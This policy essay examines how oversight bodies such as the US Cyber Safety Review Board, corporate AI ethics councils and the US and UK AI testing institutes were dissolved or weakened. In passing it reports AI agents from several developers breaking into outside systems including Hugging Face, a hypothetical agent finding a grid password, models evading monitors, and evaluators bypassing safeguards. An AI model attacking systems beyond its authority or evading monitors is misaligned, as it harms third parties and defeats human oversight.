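The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The board interviewed 20 organisations and found that other cloud companies used protections that Microsoft lacked. It recommended that cloud companies provide basic logs at no extra charge, and that Microsoft's leaders consider delaying new features until security improved.

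While it was still operating, the board also got Microsoft to correct a false public statement. Microsoft had published a blog post in September 2023 about the likely cause of the theft. It admitted to the board in November that the post was inaccurate, but did not update it until 12 March 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly about a correction and eight days before the date of the board's report. If the board had been dissolved earlier, it could not have kept pressing Microsoft for the correction.

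Although the board had no legal power over Microsoft, the company promised to carry out all its recommendations, and Microsoft's chief executive told staff to put security ahead of other priorities. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) credits the board's report with this change. Jeff Greene led the team that drafted the 2021 order and later sat on the board, so he has a stake in its reputation. Microsoft's promises are documented, but they do not show how much safer its products became.

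### Competitors and officials as members

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, complained at a congressional hearing in 2024 that the board included executives from Google and other competitors. He warned that the next company might cooperate less than Microsoft had. His objection has some merit, because a rival's executive could learn about Microsoft's weaknesses, and the rival could gain customers from a harsh report.

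The Cyber Safety Review Board required members to disclose their finances and step aside from any review of their employer's products or a competitor's. According to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), DHS had recused four members from the Microsoft review. ProPublica later counted six, including the vice chair from Google, and reported that colleagues from the same agencies replaced the three government employees. The recusals dealt with the most obvious conflicts, but they also removed people who knew how a large cloud service works.

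Giving the board stronger powers would have made the problem worse. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, told senators that members from private companies might subpoena their competitors, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The Biden administration's proposal would have let only the federal members vote on subpoenas, but Miller thought this would still leave an apparent conflict of interest.

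The federal members also had conflicts of interest. Senator Ron Wyden suspected that the board had avoided investigating the SolarWinds attack because a review would have documented serious government negligence. DHS replied that others had already studied the attack closely. Wyden offered no direct proof of the motive, but ProPublica found that Microsoft had long known of a flaw the Russian hackers used, and that no public government review had examined that flaw.

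Tarah Wheeler, who runs a cybersecurity firm, thought the board's design was wrong. In *Written Testimony for The Cyber Safety Review Board*, Wheeler (2024) asked senators to imagine the head of the aviation regulator and an airline's chief revenue officer running air crash investigations. She wanted the board to have full-time investigators, a budget and subpoena power, and complained that it had picked subjects whose remedies everyone already knew. The board's Microsoft report, published after she testified, partly addressed that complaint.

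Officials knew the board was fragile. DHS drafted a law to make it permanent, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), but a year later the bill still had no sponsor in Congress. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) argued that such a board needs to be insulated from changes of government.

### The dismissal

On 20 January 2025, the day the US administration changed, acting DHS secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all current memberships of the department's advisory committees with immediate effect. In a memo quoted in Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025), he gave the aim as "eliminating the misuse of resources" and invited members to reapply. According to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*, DHS then gave a different explanation,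 saying it would no longer tolerate committees that "push agendas" against national security, the president's agenda or constitutional rights.

Neither statement criticised any particular piece of the board's work. The saving must also have been small, since the members were unpaid.

Mark Green, the Republican who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, defended the dismissals, saying the new DHS leadership should be able to appoint its own members or decide that another body would do the job better. Brian Harrell, an official from Trump's first term, said such changes were common with any new administration. A former DHS adviser disagreed, writing in the blog post *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that the dismissals were contrary to how the department had run its committees before.

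Green's argument would have been stronger if the administration had appointed replacements. In September 2025 Greene wrote that it had appointed nobody, although it had left the 2021 order in force. The board therefore still existed legally but had no members.

### What became of the Salt Typhoon inquiry

The unfinished inquiry concerned hackers Microsoft had named Salt Typhoon. They had entered the networks of Verizon, AT&T and other carriers, including equipment used for court-ordered wiretaps, and obtained private communications of officials and members of both 2024 presidential campaigns. The board had done less than half of its analysis, according to heise online's *"Gift" to China*. TechRadar's *‘You’re fired’* reported that a source expected any new members would probably have to start from scratch.

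Three months later the inquiry had not resumed. Representative Doris Matsui said the closure had left the government's investigation "in limbo" (Nextgov/FCW, *Salt Typhoon hacks ‘a wake up call’ to secure telecom services*, 2025). Jamil Jaffer, a former board member, said no government body was looking into the hacks adequately (Livesay, *Former CSRB member calls for revival of investigation into Salt Typhoon campaign*, 2025). Four Democratic senators complained in a letter that the public was losing a fuller account of what had happened (The Record, *Senators call on Trump admin to reinstate cyber review board*).

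All of these critics were political opponents of the administration or had served on the board. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Congressional Oversight on Salt Typhoon* is useful because it criticises the board too, calling its inquiry "abortive" and noting that it began during the attack. The paper found no other concerted effort by the administration to understand the hack.

In September 2026, two senators proposed a bill to create a group of officials and companies that would write voluntary security practices for the telecoms industry (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). If the bill passes, the group will have to decide which practices matter most without the findings that the dissolved board was meant to supply.

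The board's notes and the companies' submissions probably stayed with DHS, since the board was part of the department. There is no public sign that another investigator has taken them over. Handing them on could be awkward anyway, because companies had cooperated with the board voluntarily. Greene, then a senior official at CISA, recalls that victims of Salt Typhoon worried that his agency would pass what they told it to the board. He spent considerable time from late autumn until his departure in January assuring them that it would not. A new body would have to give those assurances again to companies that had just seen the last one dissolved.

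The members mostly kept quiet about what they had learned. TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* reports that most members it contacted declined to comment or did not reply. This was partly the board's habit. When Wheeler had earlier asked members about finished reviews, she was told their work was confidential. They can still use their general expertise in their other jobs, but what they had learned about how the hackers got in would have reached the public mainly through the report they never finished.

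### Britain's data ethics board

The UK government founded the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018 to advise it on AI and the use of data. A former senior official said staff had wondered whether the centre would become a statutory body or at least move to arm's length from ministers, and "the assumption was that was where we were headed". As a statutory body, it could have scrutinised public bodies' use of algorithms, for instance to predict welfare fraud. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reports that ministers lost interest in the centre over the terms of four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state. In 2023 the government brought it fully inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

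The eight independent experts on the centre's advisory board learned in August 2023 that the government would disband the board, which closed on 9 September, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*. The government made no announcement and updated the board's web page in a way that sent no email to subscribers. Neil Lawrence, the interim chair, said nobody had discussed the decision with him. The board closed weeks before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety.

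The department said that it had appointed the board for a fixed term and now wanted to draw on "a broader group of expertise", consulting people from a pool as projects required. This reasoning has some merit, since a project on police software and one on medical privacy need different specialists, and no board of eight can cover every subject.

But the department decides when to consult the pool and whom to ask. Suppose a ministry plans to use an algorithm to decide which benefit claims to investigate. A standing board can put the plan on its agenda, record its objections in the minutes and return to it at the next meeting, while an expert in the pool may never hear about it. The old board's members had also gone through the standard public appointments process, unlike the experts in the pool.

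The practical loss was probably smaller than in the American case. The centre kept its staff and projects, and a former board member praised how professionally the staff had treated the board's advice. The board also could not make anyone act on its advice. The centre had written a standard form for public bodies to describe the algorithms they use, but central government had not widely adopted it even while the board existed.

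### Google, Axon and Twitter

Google announced an outside council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019 and cancelled it on 4 April, before it had met. More than two thousand employees had signed a petition against one of its eight members, Kay Coles James, head of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member had already withdrawn. Google gave the council no notice period. It said it would find other ways to get outside opinions, but it did not appoint another council.

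Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board that sometimes changed the company's plans. In 2019 Axon followed the board's advice not to put face recognition on its cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive then announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings.

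Members of Axon's board had urged the company to hold back before it announced the project. Axon paused the project three days after the announcement, but nine members resigned the next day. Axon had not dissolved the board. The members left because they had concluded that the company would use their names without listening to them. Their resignations drew public attention to a vote that few people had heard of, but they could use that tactic only once. Axon later formed an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which, like the old board, could only advise.

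Twitter's Trust and Safety Council consisted of about a hundred organisations and experts who advised the company on subjects such as child abuse, harassment and suicide. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On 8 December three members resigned and warned that users were becoming less safe. Four days later, shortly before a scheduled council meeting, Twitter dissolved the council by email and told members it was "not the best structure" for getting outside advice. Musk had said in October that he would form a new council on content moderation with widely differing viewpoints, but he never did.

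### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to prevent them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that both accounts describe senior staff who are each responsible for one area, such as biological or cyber risk. OpenAI added that these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The accounts disagree on whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, and Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, admits that it should have asked OpenAI for comment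 before publishing its own.

Preparedness was an internal team that worked for the managers whose products it assessed, so closing it would not remove an independent check. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The concern is losing a single team that could compare risks across areas. If a model is slightly below the danger level in cybersecurity and also unusually good at avoiding monitors, specialists who review those results separately may each find theirs acceptable. Jain could still put the results together, but the company has also lost experienced people who might have helped her, including the safety leader Johannes Heidecke, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

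### Five kinds of loss

| Body | Open inquiries | Records | Access | Expertise | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Salt Typhoon, less than half finished | Probably with DHS, with no known later use | Voluntary cooperation that a successor would have to win again | Outside experts and senior officials | No report on Salt Typhoon |
| UK advisory board | None, only advice on projects | Minutes | Regular contact with the centre's staff | Eight experts, some of whom the government may still consult | No further minutes |
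| Google's council | None | None | None yet in use | Advisers who never met | A planned summary of its discussions |
| Axon's board | Its work on Taser drones | Earlier reports remain public | Briefings on products before launch | Nine members | Its regular reports |
| Twitter's council | Consultation on safety policies | Not publicly known | Meetings with staff | About a hundred organisations and experts | Little, as most of its advice was private |
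| OpenAI's Preparedness team (disputed) | Assessments continue elsewhere in the company | Presumably still inside OpenAI | None | No job losses reported from the change itself | No known change |

An organisation can store records and hire new experts, but access is harder to pass on because it usually depends on trust in particular people. For example, if METR closed, its findings about Anthropic might survive in its reports, but Anthropic would not have to give another evaluator an employee's access. Even if it did, the new evaluator would need time to learn where the relevant records are and which engineers to ask.

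Delay also makes an inquiry less useful. The Microsoft review took just over seven months from its announcement to the date on the report. If new members had restarted the Salt Typhoon review in April 2025 and worked at that speed, they would have finished around November, a year after the original board was working on it. By then witnesses would have forgotten details or changed jobs, and the companies would have replaced some of the equipment.

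The loss from dissolving a review body is easiest to overlook when the body has no inquiry open. After the Microsoft report, the board could have asked the company which recommendations it had carried out. Microsoft can still report its own progress, but it no longer has to expect questions from the people who wrote the recommendations.

### Why closure was easy

No law or contract entitled any of these bodies to continue. A single memo removed the American board's members. The British government only had to let appointments expire. Google and Twitter withdrew their invitations, and OpenAI could reorganize its staff as any employer can.

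The executive order gave the review body little protection. A president can revoke a predecessor's order without asking Congress, but Trump did not even need to revoke this one. Huffman dismissed the members and left the order in place, so there was no repeal to debate. Fixed terms are weak protection for a similar reason. They may stop a government from dismissing an adviser in the second year, but in Britain the end of the members' terms was given as the reason for closing the board.

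Two days after the dismissals, Kemba Walden, a former acting National Cyber Director, told a House hearing that Congress should write the board into law and make it independent of DHS. If Congress had done so earlier, only Congress could have abolished the board. To keep the board's seats filled, the law would also have needed to limit the grounds for dismissal, set a deadline for filling vacancies, and let members stay until their successors arrived.

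A company can bind itself more firmly than the White House did here. Meta cannot take back the money it has already paid into its Oversight Board's trust. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee rests partly on an agreement with California's attorney general that neither side can end alone. Either company could still withhold resources from its reviewers or ignore them, but it could not dismiss them all with one memo without raising legal questions.

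### When closing a body is justified

Some of the criticism of the American board was fair. Part-time members with jobs in the industry will often have conflicts of interest, and each recusal leaves fewer people to do the work. Greene concedes that the board should never have reviewed Lapsus$, because the industry already knew the gang well and the government had no special insight. He calls the board's close connection to CISA perhaps the biggest mistake in its design, and says the board should not start a review while an attack is under way.

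Those are good reasons to rebuild the board, and the last would have justified postponing the Salt Typhoon inquiry in late 2024. But that reason was weakening by the time DHS dismissed the members in January 2025, because AT&T and Verizon had announced that the hackers were out of their networks. DHS could have asked the members to finish a narrower report by a fixed date, or given the inquiry to named officials, before replacing the board.

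Google had less to lose by starting again, since its council had no work in progress and many of the company's own staff rejected it. But the quarrel was mainly about one member, which does not explain why Google never appointed a better council. At Axon, the old board's own members made the case for ending it. If a company disregards its board's vote within weeks, the board can do harm by staying, because customers may assume from its existence that somebody has approved the product. Twitter did not name any failing in its email that the council could have corrected.

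Duplication can be a sound reason if the other review covers the same ground and the public can read it. The SolarWinds case shows why both conditions matter. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, first found that the board had failed to carry out the review the president ordered. DHS objected that doing it now would be "duplicative". The auditors relented and accepted the Log4j report, which mentions SolarWinds only once outside its footnotes, together with a secret review by the National Security Council. ProPublica reported that the auditors had not read the secret review but had interviewed people who contributed to it.

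## Can a government institute lose its independence without being closed?

The US government's AI testing centre is still open, unlike the Cyber Safety Review Board. In late 2026 it had staff, a budget and access to new models. But it had stopped publishing how those models performed, it had no permanent head, and some of its staff were reportedly answering to the White House.

The centre is part of the Commerce Department, so it has never been independent of the government as a whole. It can still be independent enough of the politicians above it for its technical staff to reach and publish findings those politicians dislike. A government can reduce that independence without closing the centre.

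### Three names in three years

The centre began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency. Its job was to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring companies and researchers together in a consortium, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. OpenAI and Anthropic let it test their models under voluntary agreements, so it could not compel a developer that refused.

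On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said. The centre kept its voluntary agreements and its testing, but its new mandate focused on national security: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and hidden faults in foreign models. Earlier that year, staff had been told to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" in AI systems, according to a Wired report cited in Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*.

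Some people outside the administration welcomed the change. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought it reflected an understanding that innovation and security go together. He thought the remaining challenge was to give the centre enough resources and authority. The centre also kept publishing material that was awkward for the industry, including the paper by Rao and colleagues on how badly companies monitor AI in use.

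The centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), from an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents other than statutes, as STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) explains.

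This change seems to have affected little beyond vocabulary. NIST's page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. Hatheway (2026) objected to that phrase in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, when the centre still had its previous name. She argued that a body that presents itself this way and tests models only by agreement is not independent of the industry, however rigorous its tests are.

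### The halt in published evaluations

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days into his tenure, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. The Washington Post reported that the White House acted after realising where he had worked (cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*). A recent job at a company under review is a fair concern, but Burns could have stepped aside from tests of Anthropic's models. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had come from OpenAI, so the centre evidently did not exclude people who had worked for a developer.

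Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has since led the centre as acting director.

In May the centre announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to have their models tested. The announcement then disappeared from the centre's website. White House officials had ordered its removal, according to unnamed people quoted in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times.

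On 2 June Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government review before release. The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to design a classified testing process (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The following week the Journal reported that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the order.

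The account of who gave that instruction, and why, also comes from unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman did not address the instruction in her reply but said the whole administration was working closely together. The halt is easier to confirm, because anyone can see that the assessments stopped appearing.

The centre kept testing models internally, so officials could still learn what it found, but outsiders could no longer compare those findings with what the government did next. In June, for example, the government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for nearly three weeks. Transformer reported that the centre seemed to have tested the technology days earlier, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders. A published assessment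 would have let readers judge whether the models were dangerous enough to justify the controls.

Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), which does not name them. In a 3 August letter on related but different matters, five Democratic senators asked how the administration decides to restrict access to a model, as MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported, and complained that much about the new testing framework remained unclear.

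The framework was still secret in November. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for key documents about it and reached an agreement with the government in September, but Cairncross's office declined to hand them over (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The public therefore has neither the centre's results nor the rules for the tests.

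The centre has still published some guidance under its latest name. NIST lists its guide to preparing for incidents while training and evaluating AI. The guide may help developers, but it does not replace a report on how a particular model behaved.

### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office. This account comes from The Information, which relied on unnamed officials. One of them said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal.

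Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. It cited two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. Both reports describe control moving towards the White House, but they differ on whether the arrangement was formal. The White House did not answer Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could now alter or mute the centre's findings, but neither report describes an altered finding.

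Others expect the centre to gain from being closer to the president. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. The treatment of Mythos and Fable supports this, because the centre's experts might at least have corrected technical mistakes if they had been present when the president's advisers argued over the ban.

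Closeness might also bring money, which the centre badly needs. It receives $10 million a year from Congress. Transformer put the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. But a president can only ask Congress for a larger regular budget. A bill in the House would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and write its role into law, which would make the centre harder for an administration to sideline. At the end of November, Associated Press still gave the budget as $10 million.

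More influence would not make up for the centre's loss of openness. An adviser who persuades the president in private may improve a decision, but the public still cannot tell whether the evidence supported it. The centre could have both influence and openness, because a White House that welcomed its advice could also let it publish a summary of each test after the decision.

OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has also campaigned for it to have more money and responsibility. The company may value the centre's expertise, but it also has a commercial reason to prefer a familiar tester over security agencies that might delay a release.

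### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, five days after six companies signed the White House Accord. It is a group of senior officials who coordinate the government's AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

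The centre tests models, while the Force's stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. No public document appears to place one under the other, and neither Kratsios nor Cairncross is among the Force's named leaders. If the reports about the centre are right, its senior staff answer to two White House officials while a separate group decides what the government should do about AI.

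Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody knew what authority the role would carry or whether it would include reviewing the most advanced models. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted that the government has released nothing that would let the Force enforce the Accord.

The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the government, STL.News reported, citing Reuters. It must also examine how companies report breaches and other incidents. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report would be due around 1 February 2027. It could recommend a larger role for the centre or leave it out. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that putting intelligence and defence officials in charge frames safety as a matter for secrecy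 and executive discretion.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of a government department and has no statute of its own. It has far more money than the American centre. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British one, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer used the $15 million figure for the American centre and found that the British institute had almost six times the funding, or just under $90 million, and more than three times the staff.

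Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and dissolved the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. The government confirmed the change two days later in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). It divided the department's work among other departments and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. A new AI Taskforce there would set overall strategy.

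The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* But the institute kept working, and in late November its website still described it as part of the abolished department.

| | US centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute | No statute |
| Location in government | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 |
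| Yearly budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Leadership in late 2026 | Acting director | Two directors |
| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers |
| Published test results | Halted in June 2026 | A regular report, and findings in developers' own documents |

The British institute is no better protected than the American centre if a developer refuses access. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its public release. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that by October the institute again had early access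 to major American models. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology policy, pointed out that the government's latest safety announcement placed no obligation on developers.

The institute could lose access if it is too critical, as METR and Redwood could at OpenAI. It has still published a good deal, including the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of testing and found that evaluators could get around the safeguards of every system they had tested. The government said the report would be published regularly but would not recommend policies (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*).

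Developers also publish some of the institute's work. Transformer reported that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The American centre may still have found some, because the developers chose what to include.

On 29 November the institute's two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control it, though they were highly uncertain. They added that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The prime minister's office and the institute both published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

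The government would have been very unlikely to publish such a warning if it wanted to silence its institute. But Burnham was also seeking an international agreement on AI and cited the letter when arguing for one. Findings that contradicted a policy the prime minister wanted to keep would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

### Signs an outsider could check

Outsiders can sometimes see the results of political pressure on an institute in who leads it, what it may study, whom it reports to and what it publishes, even though they rarely see the meetings where politicians apply that pressure.

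A vacancy can weaken an institute's independence, because an acting head who also runs the parent body has less time for the institute and may have less standing to resist an instruction. The American centre had been without a permanent director for more than four months by early December. But Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that an unnamed department official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary, and that Raman was already considering candidates in July.

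The British institute also had an interim director, appointed in autumn 2025 (Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*), and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, gave up that full-time post in September 2026 for personal reasons. The institute kept publishing throughout. A vacancy may only reflect slow recruitment, and a government can fill a post with someone chosen for loyalty. Burns's removal is better evidence of political control than the later vacancy because the White House intervened to bring it about.

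Both governments replaced "safety" in their institute's name in 2025 and put more weight on security. A narrower mandate does not show that an institute has lost its independence, because it may still be free to reach unwelcome conclusions about the subjects it keeps.

A government can also leave an institute's mandate unchanged and give its work to other bodies. The order of June 2026 assigned the new classified tests to other agencies, although the centre still has some role in the framework. In July the White House left the centre out of Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of security flaws, as NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted. Outsiders who read only the centre's mandate would have missed both changes.

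Both institutes' reporting lines moved closer to the head of government in 2026. The British institute already had a link to the prime minister, because Jade Leung had also been the prime minister's adviser on AI (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). According to Transformer, such links helped to explain why the British institute had more influence than the American centre.

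A new reporting line shows who can give instructions, but not what those instructions are. The public may also learn of it late. Britain announced its change in a public fact sheet, but Lutnick's reported invitation to the two White House officials did not appear in the press for about six months.

Unpublished results are the sign that most clearly separates the two institutes, since the British one still publishes its findings. But an institute may have good reasons not to publish. If it finds that a model can break into a common type of hospital software, a detailed report could help attackers before the hospitals have fixed the flaw. Outsiders can't tell a report withheld for this reason from one that officials suppressed because it embarrassed a favoured company.

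The institute could make it easier to tell whether reports are being delayed for security reasons by publishing a list of the models it has tested, with a release date for each delayed report. The list would give attackers little help. If a government refused to allow even that, security would be a less convincing explanation for the delays.

Continued publication can also be a misleading sign of independence. The American centre has published assessments of Chinese models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Criticising a foreign competitor carries little political risk in Washington, so these reports are weaker evidence of the centre's independence than a critical assessment of an American model would be.

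## What fills the gap while a successor is delayed?

A weakened institute still does some of its work, but when a body has closed or does not yet exist, the work falls to whoever is willing to do it, and some goes undone. In early December 2026, the United States had no working board to investigate major cyber incidents. It also had no common body to set standards for the most advanced AI models, although the White House and three of the largest developers had all considered one.

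### Bills to replace the cyber board

There is no public sign that the Cyber Safety Review Board has met since the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dismissed its members in January 2025. The four Democratic senators who complained about the unfinished Salt Typhoon inquiry also asked Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, to bring the board back, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*. By autumn 2026, members of Congress were instead proposing to create new boards by statute.

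Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September. It would create a board of five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). Members would serve five-year terms, and no more than three could belong to one party. The new board could subpoena witnesses and would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts, whereas the old board had to rely on unpaid members and companies' goodwill. The new board would not decide who was legally at fault.

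Under Markey's bill, the board would have to publish its findings and would run a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. Suppose a developer's AI agent finds a working password for an electricity company's control system, and an engineer stops the agent before it logs in. State incident-reporting laws would probably not cover this, because nobody was harmed. The engineer could tell the board without giving her name, and the board could warn other developers.

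Johnson says the board would mainly study attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face breach may not qualify, since the victim was a private company. But the board could also study weaknesses in the AI supply chain, and many developers depend on Hugging Face for models and data. The board would have a weaker claim to investigate the Medicare portal case because the portal belongs to a foreign government, even though the agent belonged to an American company.

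Markey's bill has made no public progress since he introduced it. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January, he will have to reintroduce it.

On 18 November Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced a later House bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, discussed the proposal in the context of a series of technology outages. A majority of the board's members would have to vote for each investigation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. The old board, by contrast, mostly had to wait for officials to assign it a case.

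However, the House bill would put the new board inside CISA, the cybersecurity agency that ran the old one, and so repeat the close connection that Greene regretted. CISA helps hacked companies, and they may tell it less if they think the information will end up in a public report. A bill that DHS drafted in 2023 would similarly have kept the board within the department. Markey's board would be independent and coordinate with the commerce secretary.

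### Who investigated in the meantime?

Developers mostly filled the gap themselves. Johnson notes that OpenAI and Anthropic largely control both the investigation of their own incidents and what the public learns about them. METR and Redwood Research were able to explain much of what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, but only on terms they had agreed with OpenAI. Australia's parliament extracted an apology and some admissions over Medicare, but it had little power to compel more.

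Several tasks went undone, as far as is publicly known. No one finished the inquiry into how the Salt Typhoon hackers entered the telephone networks. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood did not cover how the company handled the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face breach, and no outsider has published an examination of that.

No one has published a comparison of similar incidents at different developers. Agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all attacked outside systems in 2026. An investigator with access to all three companies could check whether they made the same mistake in isolating their tests, or whether one had a safeguard that the others lacked. The old board made this kind of comparison for cloud providers when it compared Microsoft's protections with those of its competitors. METR and Redwood could not compare AI developers because OpenAI's invitation covered only OpenAI's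 records.

### The proposal for an AI standards body

Unlike an investigation board, which explains what went wrong after an incident, a standards body would decide beforehand what developers have to test and report. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body led by the United States. He modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms and gets its funding from them.

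*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) summarises his plan. Developers would submit their models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but once the process had been shown to work, it would become a condition of deploying a model in the United States.

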